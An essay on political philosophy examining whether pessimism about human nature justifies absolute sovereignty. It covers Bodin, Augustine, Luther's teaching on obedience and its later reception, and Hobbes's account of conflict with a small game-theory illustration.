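# Pessimism about human nature as a case for absolute sovereignty

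## The premise, the conclusion and the gap between them

For much of its long history in political thought, pessimism about human nature has served as an argument for obedience. Its basic claim, the pessimistic premise, is that people left to themselves are wicked or dangerous enough to make life together insecure. Some writers have concluded that people therefore need a ruler with undivided power who answers to none of those he rules. Others have argued from the same premise that anyone who might become that ruler is wicked too, so nobody should hold power that others cannot stop.

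This is a puzzle. "People are wicked, so they need a master" and "people are wicked, so no one may be master" pull in opposite directions, and a consistent premise cannot entail both. At least one of the two camps must be relying on some further claim. (In fact both are.)

Four writers argued forcefully for a master. Martin Luther (1483–1546), the German monk who began the Protestant Reformation, argued in *On Secular Authority* (1523) that God gave princes the sword because true Christians are few and the wicked are many. Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679), an English philosopher who lived through the Civil War, argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that only an absolute power can keep people from returning to war with one another. Joseph de Maistre (1753–1821), a Savoyard magistrate whom the French Revolution drove into exile, argued from his *Considerations on France* (1797) onwards that fallen human beings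 cannot make a lasting government by their own will. Carl Schmitt (1888–1985), a German constitutional lawyer who sided with the Nazis after 1933, defined the sovereign in *Political Theology* (1922) as whoever decides on "the exception", his word for an emergency that existing law cannot foresee.

### Three versions of the premise

These writers do not agree about what is wrong with people, and the pessimistic premise comes in at least three versions.

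One version of this pessimism comes from the Christian doctrine of original sin, which holds that all human beings inherit a corrupted will from the fall of Adam. On this view, people do wrong knowingly and would go on doing it even if they were safe and well fed. The French jurist Jean Bodin (1529/30–1596), whose definition of sovereignty is used below, expressed a similar pessimism when he wrote that people are free to do right but more often than not lean towards "that which is forbidden", and that each comes to treat his own wishes as law. However, he wrote this in an attack on slavery, and he was thinking largely of the wickedness of slave owners.

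Another version, usually associated with Hobbes, is about self-interest and fear and implies no guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* lists its assumptions: people are similar enough in strength and wits that nobody is invulnerable, most of them badly want to stay alive, and their benevolence is limited. In a state of nature, where there is no common power over them, each person decides for himself what his survival requires. Even two quite decent people could end up fighting there. I have some reason to fear that you will attack me, so it may be sensible for me to strike first, and you can reason the same way about me.

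It is less clear whether Hobbes himself thought the causes of conflict were so innocent. According to the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, scholars still dispute whether conflict in his account comes from short-sightedness, from individually rational choices that together lead to disaster, or from the pride and spite of people whose passions overrule their judgement. If it comes from pride and spite, the fear version is somewhat closer to the sin version.

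In the remaining version, people are dangerous, by which I mean that they are always capable of becoming enemies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* explains that, for Schmitt, two groups are enemies if and only if war and mutual killing between them are possible. This does not depend on moral judgement, since people can be enemies of a group whose members they think perfectly good and live at peace with people they think bad. A religious difference might divide a country into armed camps in one century and matter to almost nobody in the next, when some other difference is likely to take its place.

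The versions of pessimism differ in what they imply a government can do. If the trouble is a corrupted will, no constitution will cure it, and a government can at most control outward behaviour. If the trouble is fear, a credible promise of safety might change how most people act. If the trouble is enmity between groups, a police force built to catch individual thieves will not help much.

The versions also have different implications for the ruler. A doctrine about every descendant of Adam convicts the king along with the cobbler. A theory about frightened people in a lawless place might let the king off, since he does not stand in that position towards his own subjects. (He does stand in it towards other kings. Hobbes gives the relations between sovereigns as one of his examples of the state of nature.)

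### What absolute sovereignty means

The conclusion needs as much care as the premise, because "absolute" is easy to misread. Bodin published his *Six Books of the Commonwealth* in 1576, in the middle of the French wars of religion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Bodin (c. 1529—1596)*, he was convinced that peace could return only if the prince held absolute and indivisible power. He complained that no jurist or philosopher had even tried to define sovereignty. Luther, writing fifty years earlier, had no such definition to work with. Bodin defined sovereignty as "absolute and perpetual power", using both adjectives in a technical sense.

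Bodin's requirement that sovereignty be "perpetual" excludes power lent for a limited time. The Roman dictator could govern as he pleased for a fixed term, but he became a subject again when it ended, so Bodin classes him as an agent of the real sovereign. A monarch's power counts as perpetual if he holds it for life.

Sovereignty is "absolute" when the sovereign can make law for everybody without needing anybody's consent. Bodin reasons that a prince who needs a superior's consent is a subject, one who needs an equal's consent shares his sovereignty, and one who needs the consent of an inferior, such as a council of nobles or the people, is not sovereign at all. Parliaments may only petition and advise. The sovereign is also not bound by his own laws, since nobody can impose on himself a command that he is not free to withdraw.

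Bodin denies that such a ruler may do whatever he likes. If absolute power meant exemption from every law, he says, there would be no sovereign prince anywhere in the world, because divine and natural law bind them all. Princes must also keep the just covenants they make with their subjects. They may not take a subject's property without just cause or levy taxes at will. Even the French king cannot override the Salic law, which governs the succession to his crown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Bodin* warns against reading him as a theorist of "absolutism", a word that entered the discussion only in the nineteenth century. Bodin's term "absolute" comes from Roman law and means that a sovereign is free from the civil laws that he or his predecessors made.

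The warning is fair, but it leaves open who enforces the limits. Bodin's limits are genuine in law, but no court on earth can apply them. In *Of the Different Kinds of Commonwealth*, the second of the six books, he says that a subject may refuse a command that breaks the law of God or nature, but must then flee, hide or die rather than raise a hand against his king, even if the king has committed "all the evil, impious, and cruel deeds imaginable". A foreign prince may come to the rescue, and God will judge the king in the end, but no one inside the kingdom has standing to judge him.

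Absolute sovereignty here means supreme power that is undivided, unlimited by human law and not answerable to its subjects. Bodin allows that a king, a ruling minority or the people as a whole can hold it, provided that one person or body holds all of it.

Absolute sovereignty is easily confused with strong government. Bodin remarks that the Constable of France had ten times the power of both Roman consuls put together, but was still only a subject. He also describes a good-natured king who cannot refuse a petition for mercy, so that assassins go free and the people suffer "ten thousand" tyrants instead of one. That king is fully sovereign but hopelessly weak. A modern state with a large army and honest courts is very strong, but none of its officers is sovereign.

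Absolute power does not have to be arbitrary. Bodin divides monarchies into royal, despotic and tyrannical, and all three can be equally sovereign. A royal monarch obeys natural law and leaves his subjects their liberty and property. A despot owns both by right of conquest in a just war. A tyrant violates natural law. This distinction is sound, but it concerns only how rulers behave, and the subjects of a sovereign tyrant have no more remedies than the subjects of a good king. Anyone who accepts the pessimistic premise ought therefore to feel uneasy about relying on this distinction.

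The last is totalitarianism, a term that Italian writers coined in the 1920s. A totalitarian government tries to direct belief, work, family life and leisure as well as outward conduct. Sovereignty concerns who has final authority, and a sovereign may use that authority very little. A king could make a dozen laws, answer to nobody for them, and otherwise leave his people alone. Every hour of the day might be regulated under an elected council, even if voters could remove it the next year.

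### Two Christian sources

Luther and Maistre wrote as Christians, and Hobbes and Schmitt wrote for readers whose thinking was shaped by Christianity. Much of the tradition these four writers share draws on two older texts.

The shorter is Romans 13:1–7, from the apostle Paul's letter to the Christians of Rome, written in the 50s AD. Paul writes that everyone must submit to the governing authorities, because all authority comes from God and God has appointed the existing rulers. Whoever resists them therefore resists what God has appointed. Paul calls the ruler God's servant, who bears the sword to bring wrath on wrongdoers. Christians should obey out of conscience as well as fear, and should pay their taxes. The emperor at the time was a pagan, probably Nero, so it is hard to read the passage as requiring obedience only to godly rulers. But Paul also says that the ruler serves God for the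 subject's good, and later readers could ask what happens when a ruler plainly does not.

The longer text is from *City of God* by Augustine (354–430), bishop of Hippo in Roman North Africa. Augustine asks how some human beings came to rule over others, and answers that God did not originally intend it. God gave man dominion over the beasts but not over other men, which is why the righteous men of early times were shepherds rather than kings. In Augustine's account, mastery arrived with sin, both as a penalty for it and as a way to preserve an order that sin would otherwise wreck. Most of the chapter is about slavery, but the remark about kings suggests a small extension to government, which readers have generally made. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Augustine* describes the state in his thought as both a divinely ordained punishment for fallen man and a sort of remedy that keeps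 what peace is possible.

Augustine's pessimism about human nature applies to rulers as well as subjects. His claim that rule is harsh because people are bad, and that they should put up with it, seems to support authority strongly. But in the same chapter he says that the "lust of ruling" lays waste men's hearts, and that a proud position harms the master as much as a lowly one benefits the servant.

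Elsewhere in the work, Augustine goes further and asks: without justice, what are kingdoms but great robberies? A robber band has a chief, a pact among its members and an agreed rule for dividing the loot. If it grows until it holds cities and subdues peoples, it is called a kingdom, "not by the removal of covetousness, but by the addition of impunity". He then tells of a pirate whom Alexander the Great had captured. When Alexander asked what he meant by infesting the sea, the pirate replied that he did with one small ship what Alexander did with a great fleet, but only Alexander was called an emperor.

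Absolute sovereignty gives a ruler impunity, at least against his own subjects, so an opponent of unlimited power can quote Augustine as easily as a supporter can. Agreement about the robbers does not settle the matter either. Bodin favoured absolute sovereignty even though he also held that commonwealths began in "force and violence", when the captain of the winning side kept his command over his followers and imposed it on the losers. He thought Aristotle and Cicero were quite wrong to suppose that people chose the first kings for their virtue.

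### The argument as it stands

Stripped of its theology and its history, the argument for a master runs as follows.

1. People, left to themselves, are wicked or dangerous enough to make life together insecure.
2. Where life together is insecure in this way, someone must restrain people by force.
3. Therefore, someone must hold supreme power that is undivided, unlimited by human law and not answerable to its subjects.

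The third step does not follow from the first two. A town full of wicked people could have three officers, each able to arrest any ordinary resident. The first officer could also arrest the second, the second could arrest the third, and the third could arrest the first. Everybody in town, including the officers, would then face someone who could restrain them, so steps 1 and 2 would be satisfied without a sovereign. Hobbes would have expected this arrangement to collapse quickly, and he may have been right, but that is a further claim about divided power that the argument does not include.

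This is a familiar mistake in logic. "Everyone has a mother" does not imply that a single person is everyone's mother. In the same way, "everyone needs somebody to restrain him" does not imply that a single person must restrain everyone. The pessimistic premise establishes a need for restraint, but leaves open who should do the restraining and on what terms.

A worse problem is that rulers are people too. If step 1 applies to them, step 3 leaves a dangerous person or assembly with nobody to restrain them, and the more pessimistic the premise, the more alarming this becomes. Bodin saw this difficulty in the case of aristocracies. He says a government made up solely of honest men is hard if not impossible to set up, because the electors would have to be honest too, and "rogues choose others like themselves". A defender of absolute sovereignty has to add a further claim, for instance that the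 ruler's position makes him less dangerous than his subjects, or that one unrestrained ruler is a smaller evil than having no ruler.

The opposite argument is also invalid as it stands. Even if every ruler is wicked, it does not follow that wicked people can check one another. The three officers, for example, might agree to rob the town together.

For a Christian reader, Romans 13 seems to supply part of what is missing, since Paul identifies the existing authorities as the ones who should restrain people. It does not obviously supply the rest, because Paul speaks of authorities in the plural and never says that there must be only one or that no human law may limit it. Still, Paul gives the argument considerable support by identifying who holds the sword and forbidding resistance to him, and Luther began with this text.

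## Luther: the sword for the wicked and the duty to obey

Luther wrote his main work on government, *Temporal Authority* (1523, also translated as *On Secular Authority*), because several princes were confiscating Bibles. His German New Testament had appeared in September 1522, and he complained that rulers in Meissen, Bavaria and Brandenburg were already ordering their subjects to hand in their copies. He explains that he had once written to tell the German nobility what to do, and since that had achieved so little, he would now tell them what to leave alone. Critics would later blame the treatise for German obedience, although it began as advice about which orders to refuse.

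Before Luther can limit the sword, he has to explain how Christians can have one at all. Christ tells his followers not to resist evil, while Paul says in Romans 13 that the ruler bears the sword as God's servant. Medieval theologians had reconciled these passages by treating Christ's hardest commands as advice for people who wanted to be perfect. Luther thinks this makes Christ a liar to spare the princes embarrassment, and he insists that the commands bind every Christian.

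### Wolves and sheep in one fold

Luther's own solution is to divide mankind in two. True believers belong to the kingdom of God. They do more than any law could demand and would rather suffer a wrong than commit one, so among themselves they need no judges or hangmen. Luther says only a fool would write statutes telling an apple tree to bear apples and not thorns. Everyone else belongs to the kingdom of the world. That includes nearly everybody, because he thinks there is scarcely one true Christian among thousands, even among the baptized. Without the sword, he argues, people would "devour one another".

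Luther therefore holds that God rules in two ways, a distinction that later theologians called the two kingdoms. God rules souls by the gospel, which makes people righteous. He rules outward conduct by law and the sword, which force the wicked to keep the peace, much as a chain stops a savage animal from biting without taming it.

Luther says that someone who tried to govern a country by the gospel alone would be like a shepherd who put wolves, lions, eagles and sheep into one fold and told them to be good to one another. The shepherd assures them that there is plenty of food and that they need not fear dogs or clubs. The sheep would keep the peace, but they would not live long. Since there is plenty of food, Luther's wolves kill from a corrupted will and not from hunger.

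This is a good argument for having some government, though several dogs might guard the fold, just as three officers might police the town.

*The Ethics of Martin Luther*, which the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America has put online, argues that Luther did not base temporal government only or even primarily on sin, since it also includes marriage, property and every ordinary occupation. That seems right about government in general, but Luther does justify the sword by wickedness, and the dispute about obedience is about the sword.

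Luther argues that the few sheep, who need no ruler themselves, should obey one because their neighbours need it. A Christian pays his taxes out of love, and he should offer to serve as a hangman if the country is short of them and he is qualified. He may use the sword for other people, but not on his own behalf. (Luther allows that a man like Samson might avenge himself with a pure heart, but he advises his readers to become like Samson first.) Much of what Luther later wrote about rebellion depends on this rule.

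### What a prince may not command

Luther gives temporal government authority over life, property and outward affairs, but not over belief. His reasons are practical as well as biblical. A judge cannot decide a case that he can neither see nor hear, and no prince can see into a heart. Threats only make frightened people lie about what they believe. Luther adds that because heresy is spiritual, nobody can hack it to pieces with iron or drown it in water.

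Luther holds that a subject whose prince demands his New Testament must refuse to surrender a single page. If officers come and take it, he must let them and bear whatever punishment follows. Luther applies the same rule to war. Nobody may follow a prince whom he knows to be in the wrong, but a subject who has tried hard to find out whether the prince is right, and cannot, may obey with a clear conscience. Subjects thus keep their private judgement of whether the ruler's commands are just. They may act on it by refusing to obey, but never by force.

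This is only part of absolute sovereignty, because Luther's prince does not answer to his subjects but has an emperor above him and no authority over faith. Human law binds him rather loosely. Luther wants a prince to hold the law as firmly as the sword and to decide for himself when to apply it strictly. His model is Duke Charles of Burgundy. A nobleman had promised to release a prisoner if the man's wife slept with him, but afterwards he had the prisoner killed and gave her the body. The duke made the nobleman marry the widow, had him beheaded once the wedding day was over, and gave her his property. Luther admires this decision and says no lawbook could have produced it.

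Nobody could enforce the limit on rulers' power over belief, and Luther himself did not keep to it. In 1523 he wrote that burning every Jew and heretic would not convert one of them. But by 1530 he wanted rulers to punish some kinds of false teaching as public blasphemy, and in 1543 he urged them to burn synagogues and confiscate Jewish books.

### God's hangmen

Luther did not think rulers were better than their subjects. He says that a wise prince is "a mighty rare bird," that an upright one is rarer still, and that most are the biggest fools or the worst scoundrels on earth. He accuses the princes of his day of heaping tax upon tax and behaving worse than thieves. He also warns princes not to trust any counsellor completely, even an angel, because Lucifer was an angel.

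So Luther cannot defend obedience by exempting the ruler from original sin. He calls princes God's hangmen, and a hangman can be wicked and still execute the guilty. He also argues that a bad people deserves a bad prince. "Frogs must have their storks", he writes, alluding to the fable in which the frogs ask for a better king and get a stork that eats them.

This explanation is weak because it fits any ruler. If the prince is good, God is being gracious, and if he is bad, God is punishing the country. This may help a believer endure a tyrant, but it gives no reason to expect that the tyrant will do less harm than the people he restrains. Luther needed such a reason once those people rebelled.

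### The revolt of 1525

In March 1525 peasants in Upper Swabia drew up Twelve Articles, demanding, among other things, an end to serfdom and the right to choose their own pastors, and they asked Luther for his opinion. He wrote the *Admonition to Peace* at the end of April. According to *Martin Luther, Ermahnung zum Frieden, Augsburg 1525*, a page in the Bavarian online archive bavarikon, he still had some sympathy for their cause and had not yet heard of violent clashes. He told the lords that their own greed had caused the revolt. He told the peasants that a ruler's wickedness does not entitle his subjects to punish him, and he advised both sides to accept arbitration.

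By the time the *Admonition* came out, the peasants were storming castles and monasteries. In May, Luther's *Against the Robbing and Murdering Hordes of Peasants* accused them of breaking their oaths of obedience and plundering, all in the name of the gospel. Luther argued that rebellion is worse than simple murder because it spreads through a whole country like a fire. Anyone may put out a fire, so anyone may kill a rebel: "smite, slay and stab, secretly or openly". He wrote that a Christian prince should first offer the peasants terms, although they do not deserve them. If they refuse, the prince should use the sword without mercy, and if he dies doing so, he may be a martyr.

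This is hard to reconcile with what Luther had taught two years earlier, when he left punishment to people who hold office. He now made every man the judge and executioner of a rebel, though no man could judge a prince. Luther would presumably say that whoever kills a rebel is helping the authorities, not replacing them. Even so, he was giving the sword to the same fallen multitude he thought too wicked to govern itself.

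The princes' armies crushed the peasants, and some estimates of the dead run to 100,000. Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, later wrote that Luther had encouraged the first proletarian revolution and then betrayed it. Kolb (2017), in *Luther on Peasants and Princes*, calls this a myth. The treatise of 1523 supports him on the charge of betrayal, because in it Luther had already forbidden subjects to use force. Kolb also cites the historian Franz Lau, who documented many cases after 1525 in which the lower orders pressed for Luther's reforms, which is hard to explain if common people generally thought he had deserted them. None of this excuses the pamphlet's savagery. In a later open letter, Luther noted that people were calling him the devil's mouthpiece. He condemned the lords who went on killing after they had won, but he did not retract the pamphlet.

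### Why the tyrant stays

Luther stated his position more calmly in 1526 in *Whether Soldiers, Too, Can Be Saved*, written after a ducal counsellor, Asa von Kram, prompted him to consider whether soldiers could have a clear conscience. In it he sorts wars by the rank of the combatants. Equals may sometimes fight equals, and superiors may put down inferiors, but inferiors may never fight their superiors.

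In *Christians Can Be Soldiers* (2010), a modern English version of the tract, Luther admits one exception, which is that subjects may depose and imprison a ruler who has gone mad. He considers the objection that a tyrant is worse than a madman because he does much more damage, and concedes that this is a powerful argument. He replies that a tyrant still has reason and a conscience, so he might take advice and improve. This reply is weak, and Luther does not rest his case on it.

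Luther relies more heavily on the maxim that no one may be judge in his own cause. Subjects who overthrow their ruler accuse, convict and punish him in a quarrel where they are the injured party. Luther compares them to a household that kills or expels its master without first complaining to a higher authority. The pessimistic premise strengthens this argument, because sinful people exaggerate the wrongs they suffer and overlook the ones they commit, as Luther thought the peasants had done.

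But the ruler is sinful too, and when he dismisses a complaint against himself, he is also judging his own cause. Taken seriously, the maxim against judging one's own cause requires a third party to judge between ruler and subjects. For Luther, that third party is God, who can punish a tyrant through a foreign conqueror or even a rebellion, although the rebels still sin by taking part. Luther is sincere when he says that tyrants are not safe, but he offers no other court to a subject who doubts that God will intervene soon.

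Luther's remaining argument is that a mob is worse than a tyrant because it has no restraint. He considers each of its members worse than five tyrants. Once people start killing tyrants, he argues, the crowd decides who counts as one, and the Romans killed several good emperors this way. He would rather see a tyrant wrong the people a hundred times than the people wrong the tyrant once.

Luther illustrates the point with a widow who prayed for the long life of the lord who was robbing her. She had once owned ten cows. The lord's grandfather took two of them, so she prayed for his death. His son took three, and she prayed against him too. The present lord had taken four, and she was worried about what the next one would do. Luther concludes that a government is easy to change but hard to improve.

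This argument about consequences depends on evidence, and Luther's evidence is poor. He says that the nations that killed or expelled their rulers were eventually ruined: the Greeks fell to Philip of Macedon and the Romans to the Goths. But any state will fall eventually, so these examples prove little. The Swiss had thrown off their lords long before and were still independent, so Luther could say only that their end was near. Switzerland still exists five hundred years later. The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr later criticised Luther for fearing anarchy so much more than tyranny.

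Luther also compares the worst kind of resistance with an ordinary tyrant. He does not consider a prince or city council that resists in good order, a case he had to consider four years later.

### When the tyrant was the emperor

The Lutheran princes were themselves subjects of a Catholic emperor, Charles V. In his introduction to the tract on soldiers, Charles Jacobs explains how Luther at first applied his ranks to their situation. The Lutherans could fight back if Catholic princes attacked, because those princes were their equals, but they could offer only passive resistance if the emperor attacked. Luther therefore opposed a league of Protestant princes.

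In 1530 the emperor and the Catholic majority at the Diet of Augsburg, the assembly of the Empire's princes and cities, rejected the Lutherans' statement of faith and gave them until the next April to submit. War looked likely. That October the Elector of Saxony's lawyers met Luther and other theologians at Torgau. The lawyers argued that existing law allowed people to resist a judge who acted with notorious injustice, and that the emperor had no jurisdiction over faith. Lawyers and politicians in Hesse argued more boldly, from the Empire's constitution, that the emperor held his office by election and on conditions, and that the princes were governing authorities in their own right, with their own duty to protect their subjects.

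Luther and his colleagues conceded in a short statement. They said they had always taught people to obey the law and had not known that the law itself permitted armed resistance in such a case.

Luther revised his opinion of imperial law but not his theology. He could take the new position without thinking better of human nature, since it required only that more than one person could hold the sword from God. Paul had supported this by speaking of authorities in the plural. A prince who resisted the emperor to protect his people could also claim to be using the sword for others, as Luther had always said a Christian should.

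Luther stated his position publicly in *A Warning to My Dear German People* (1531), which the Trinity Foundation has put online. He imagines "as in a dream" that there is no God to upset his opponents' plans, and predicts that the plans will end in war, rebellion or both. If war comes, he says, nobody should obey an emperor's call to fight against the gospel, and he will not call those who defend themselves rebels. He still avoids telling anyone to fight and leaves it to the lawyers to decide whether resistance is lawful.

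The emperor defeated the Protestant princes in 1547 and imposed a religious settlement that the city of Magdeburg refused to accept. In April 1550, a few months before an army besieged the city, its pastors published the Magdeburg Confession. They argued that God ordains rulers to honour good and punish evil, so a ruler who sets out to destroy the good is not acting as God's servant. Lower magistrates, such as a city council, also hold their office from God and must defend their people against such a ruler. The pastors held that magistrates should put up with minor wrongs but have a duty to resist a superior who attacks true religion and law itself. The city kept its religion after the siege. Theodore Beza, John Calvin's successor in Geneva, drew on Magdeburg's example when he defended resistance in France in 1574.

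The Magdeburg doctrine keeps Luther's low view of mankind and his fear of the mob, but also his problem about judging in one's own cause. The Lutheran princes who concluded that the emperor was a tyrant had gained a good deal of church land through the Reformation, so they were not impartial either.

### The charge that Luther taught Germans to submit

Many of Luther's later critics have paid more attention to 1525 than to 1530. Ernst Troeltsch (1865–1923), a German theologian and historian, set out the scholarly version of their criticism in *The Social Teaching of the Christian Churches* (1912). He argued that Luther left Christians with one morality of love for private life and another of force for public office, so that a Lutheran official could do things in office that he would never do as a private Christian. In Troeltsch's account, the Lutheran churches ended up glorifying authority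 because they depended on princes for protection and had little basis for criticising them.

Karl Barth (1886–1968), a Swiss Reformed theologian who had lost his chair at Bonn under the Nazis, was harsher than Troeltsch. In a letter of December 1939, he told French Protestants that the Germans were suffering from Luther's error about law and gospel, and about worldly and spiritual power. He thought this error had given German paganism a religious blessing instead of restraining it. While Troeltsch was mainly describing churches too dependent to object, Barth thought the theology itself had put politics outside Christ's rule and so left it open to any leader.

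There is evidence for the charge. In June 1934 a group of Lutheran theologians thanked God in the Ansbach Memorandum for giving Germany a pious and faithful ruler in Hitler. But some versions of the charge go too far. *Luther on Authority, Law and Order*, a 1983 lecture, says the pamphlet against the peasants reaffirmed Paul's political doctrine "unconditionally". In 1525 Luther forbade armed resistance to rulers, but he had never taught that subjects must do whatever they are told.

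Hitler's opponents in the churches could quote Luther too. In May 1934 Lutheran, Reformed and United churchmen met at Barmen and adopted a declaration that Barth had largely drafted. They agreed with Luther that God appoints the state to keep justice and peace by force in an unredeemed world. They denied that the state could become the single, total order of human life, which is more or less the limit Luther set on secular authority in 1523, applied to a modern dictatorship. But the declaration mainly defended the church's independence. It did not mention the persecution of the Jews or call for resistance to the government.

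Dietrich Bonhoeffer (1906–1945), a Lutheran pastor, went further. In a 1933 essay on the church and the Jews, he accepted the Lutheran view that the church should not make policy for the state, but concluded that the church might one day have to jam the wheel of the state as well as bandage the people crushed beneath it. In his unfinished *Ethics*, he blamed later Lutherans, not Luther, for dividing life into a Christian part and a part with its own laws. He joined the conspiracy against Hitler, and the Nazis hanged him in April 1945. But he thought Germans did have the habit that Troeltsch had described. At the end of 1942, he wrote to his friends that Germans had learned obedience thoroughly and had not foreseen how it could be misused.

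Eivind Berggrav (1884–1959), the bishop of Oslo, drew on Luther most directly to support resistance. In 1941, during the German occupation of Norway, he wrote "When the Driver Is Out of His Mind", on Luther and the duty of disobedience. Luther himself had compared a prince to a coachman holding rein and lash, and had allowed subjects to depose a ruler only if he was mad. In 1942 Norway's bishops, and then most of its clergy, resigned their state offices in protest against Vidkun Quisling's collaborationist government. Berggrav spent the rest of the war under arrest.

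Norway was overwhelmingly Lutheran and still resisted Nazi rule, so Luther's doctrine cannot have been enough by itself to make a people submit. The comparison with Germany is imperfect, since Norwegians could see Quisling as an invader's puppet, while most Germans regarded Hitler as their lawful chancellor. A doctrine of obedience to lawful authority would therefore do harm mainly in Germany.

### Religion and the Nazi vote

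Protestants voted for Hitler far more often than Catholics did, which at first looks like better evidence against Luther. To explain the difference, Spenkuch and Tillmann (2018), in *Elite Influence?*, matched county and municipal election results with census data from 1925 to 1933. Spencer (2020), in *Article Note*, reports that a county's religious make-up alone accounts for about 58 per cent of the variation in the Nazi share of the vote. There were two Protestants for every Catholic in the population but about eight for every Catholic among Nazi voters, so a Protestant was roughly four times as likely as a Catholic to vote Nazi.

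Spenkuch and Tillmann adjusted for unemployment, occupation and region, in case Catholics had different jobs or had suffered less in the Depression, and the gap remained. They also made use of what an earlier version of the work, Spenkuch and Tillmann (2014), describes as a sixteenth-century peace treaty. The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 let princes choose the religion of their territories, so a village might be Catholic in 1930 because of a prince's decision centuries before rather than because of its economy at the time.

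Their own explanation is that Catholics listened to their clergy. The Catholic bishops warned against the Nazis, but some priests openly sympathised with the party. Spenkuch and Tillmann located 138 of these "brown priests" and found that the gap between Protestant and Catholic support for the Nazis was 32 to 41 per cent narrower in communities within ten miles of them. Such priests may have settled, or dared to speak, in places that already leaned towards Hitler, so this comparison alone is not decisive. But in *Who voted (and didn’t) for Hitler, and why?* (2017), the two researchers add that ordinary Catholics' resistance crumbled once the bishops dropped their opposition.

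The church condemned Communism too, yet Catholics voted Communist as often as Protestants did, which fits the argument less neatly. Spenkuch and Tillmann suggest that the Catholic Centre Party, somewhat right of centre, was an acceptable substitute for many Catholics tempted by the Nazis but not for those tempted by the Communists.

This evidence does not establish what effect Luther's doctrine had. The finding about priests helps to explain why Catholics held back, but Protestants could have voted as they did because their clergy gave no comparable warning and they had no comparable party to turn to. The same gap would then exist even if Luther had never written about princes. "Protestant" also covers Lutherans, Reformed congregations and the merged churches of Prussia, so the comparison does not isolate his teaching. Becker and Voth (2023), in *From the Death of God to the Rise of Hitler*,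 find a different pattern, with more Nazi support where Christianity of any kind had shallow roots.

Votes for the Nazis before 1933 are also hard to explain as obedience to the governing authority, which was the Weimar Republic, a state the Nazis promised to destroy. Obedience better describes the Catholics in these figures, who followed their bishops into opposition and then out of it. A fairer test of Luther's influence would compare Protestant parishes by what their pastors taught about obedience, and look at how people behaved after January 1933, when Hitler was the authority they had to obey or refuse.

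## Hobbes: why fear requires an undivided power

Luther attributed violence to corrupt wills. Hobbes demanded far more obedience than Luther did, but he started from a kinder view of the people who owe it. In *De Cive*, a treatise on government first published in 1642, he rejects the objection that his principles make everyone wicked by nature. Even if the wicked were fewer than the righteous, he says, honest people would still have to suspect others, arm themselves and sometimes attack first, "because we cannot distinguish them".

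He is just as careful about what wickedness is. Small children scream and hit their parents when they do not get what they want, and nobody calls them wicked, because they can do little harm and cannot yet reason. A wicked man, for Hobbes, is more or less a child who has grown strong without growing up. Desire, fear and anger come from nature, but he puts their evil effects down to a lack of education and experience. (He grants that Scripture calls all men wicked. He only refuses to say that nature made them so, which he thinks would be impious.)

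Hobbes thinks readers who find even this too gloomy should look at their own behaviour. They travel armed, bolt their doors against their neighbours and lock their chests against their servants, even in countries with laws and punishments. This evidence does not show that everyone is dangerous, but Hobbes does not need it to. A man locks his door because there may be one burglar in town, and he would not know him by sight.

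Even the saying that man is a wolf to man, which many people know only from Hobbes, is milder in context. In the dedication of *De Cive*, Hobbes pairs it with the saying that man is a kind of god to man. He applies the wolf saying to how cities treat each other and the god saying to how fellow citizens can treat each other.

### Why decent people strike first

Hobbes gave his best-known account of conflict in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651). He begins by claiming that people are roughly equal. The weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or by finding allies. He thinks people are roughly equal in intelligence too, because everyone is content with his own share, which he takes to be the best sign of an equal distribution.

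Hobbes finds three causes of quarrel where no common power keeps order. The first is competition, when two people want something they cannot both have. The second is distrust, which he calls "diffidence". Somebody who plants a field and builds a house must expect others to come in force and take them, and whoever takes them faces the same danger from the next invader. The safest course is therefore to master others before they can master you. The third is glory. Everyone wants his companions to value him as highly as he values himself, and people will fight over a word, a smile or a different opinion. Hobbes calls this condition war even on days when nobody is fighting, just as a spell of foul weather may include some dry hours.

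Hobbes thinks some people enter this war unwillingly. They would be "glad to be at ease within modest bounds", but others enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. People who only defend themselves do not last long among conquerors, so they have to increase their power too.

In chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, "Of the Difference of Manners", Hobbes says that all mankind has a restless desire for "power after power". His reason is that even a man content with moderate power cannot be sure of keeping it unless he acquires more. Piirimäe (2006), in *The Explanation of Conflict in Hobbes's Leviathan*, points out that power in Hobbes's sense is relative to other people's power. My wall protects me only if it is higher than your ladder, so if you buy a longer ladder, I must build a higher wall, even though neither of us has become more ambitious. We would still compete in this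 way even if there were enough food and land for everyone.

Piirimäe explains glory in a similar way. A reputation for power is a kind of power, so anyone who lets insults pass looks like an easy target. On this reading, most people seek glory to protect themselves, and only a few take pleasure in dominating others.

Fear is only part of Hobbes's explanation of conflict. In the second part of *Leviathan*, he asks why people cannot live together without government, as bees and ants do, and several of his answers have little to do with safety. He says that people compete for honour and can enjoy only what sets them above others. Many think they could govern better than their governors, and people can use words to make good look like evil. He adds that people are most troublesome when they are most at ease, because they then have leisure to show off their wisdom by correcting the government.

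A promise of protection would calm a frightened man but do little for a vain one. Hobbes's sovereign therefore has to manage opinions as well as catch thieves, which becomes important when Hobbes lists the sovereign's powers.

### How many wicked people would it take?

Hobbes gives no figures, but some invented ones make his claim easier to judge. Two strangers meet, and each must either hold back or strike. The table gives the value of each result to you, and the other person's position is the same.

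| | The other holds back | The other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 | −10 |
| You strike | 2 | 0 |

A decent person would rather live in peace (worth 3) than rob a peaceful stranger (2). A fight both are ready for is worth 0, but being struck while holding back is a disaster (−10).

Suppose a share *p* of the population always strikes, everyone else holds back, and you cannot tell who is who. Holding back is then worth 3(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 3 − 13*p* on average, and striking is worth 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 2*p*, so holding back is better only if *p* is below 1/11. If one person in ten is wicked, a decent person does better to strike at everybody she meets. The other decent people can work this out too, so they will all strike one another and get 0 instead of 3.

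Decent people also have to worry about one another. If 5 per cent of people are wicked and 5 per cent of the rest strike because they are nervous, the chance of meeting someone who strikes is 9.75 per cent. That is above the 1/11 threshold at which striking becomes the better choice, so calm people have a reason to strike as well. If everyone expects everyone else to strike, striking is the best choice even in a population with no wicked people, since it yields 0 and holding back yields −10.

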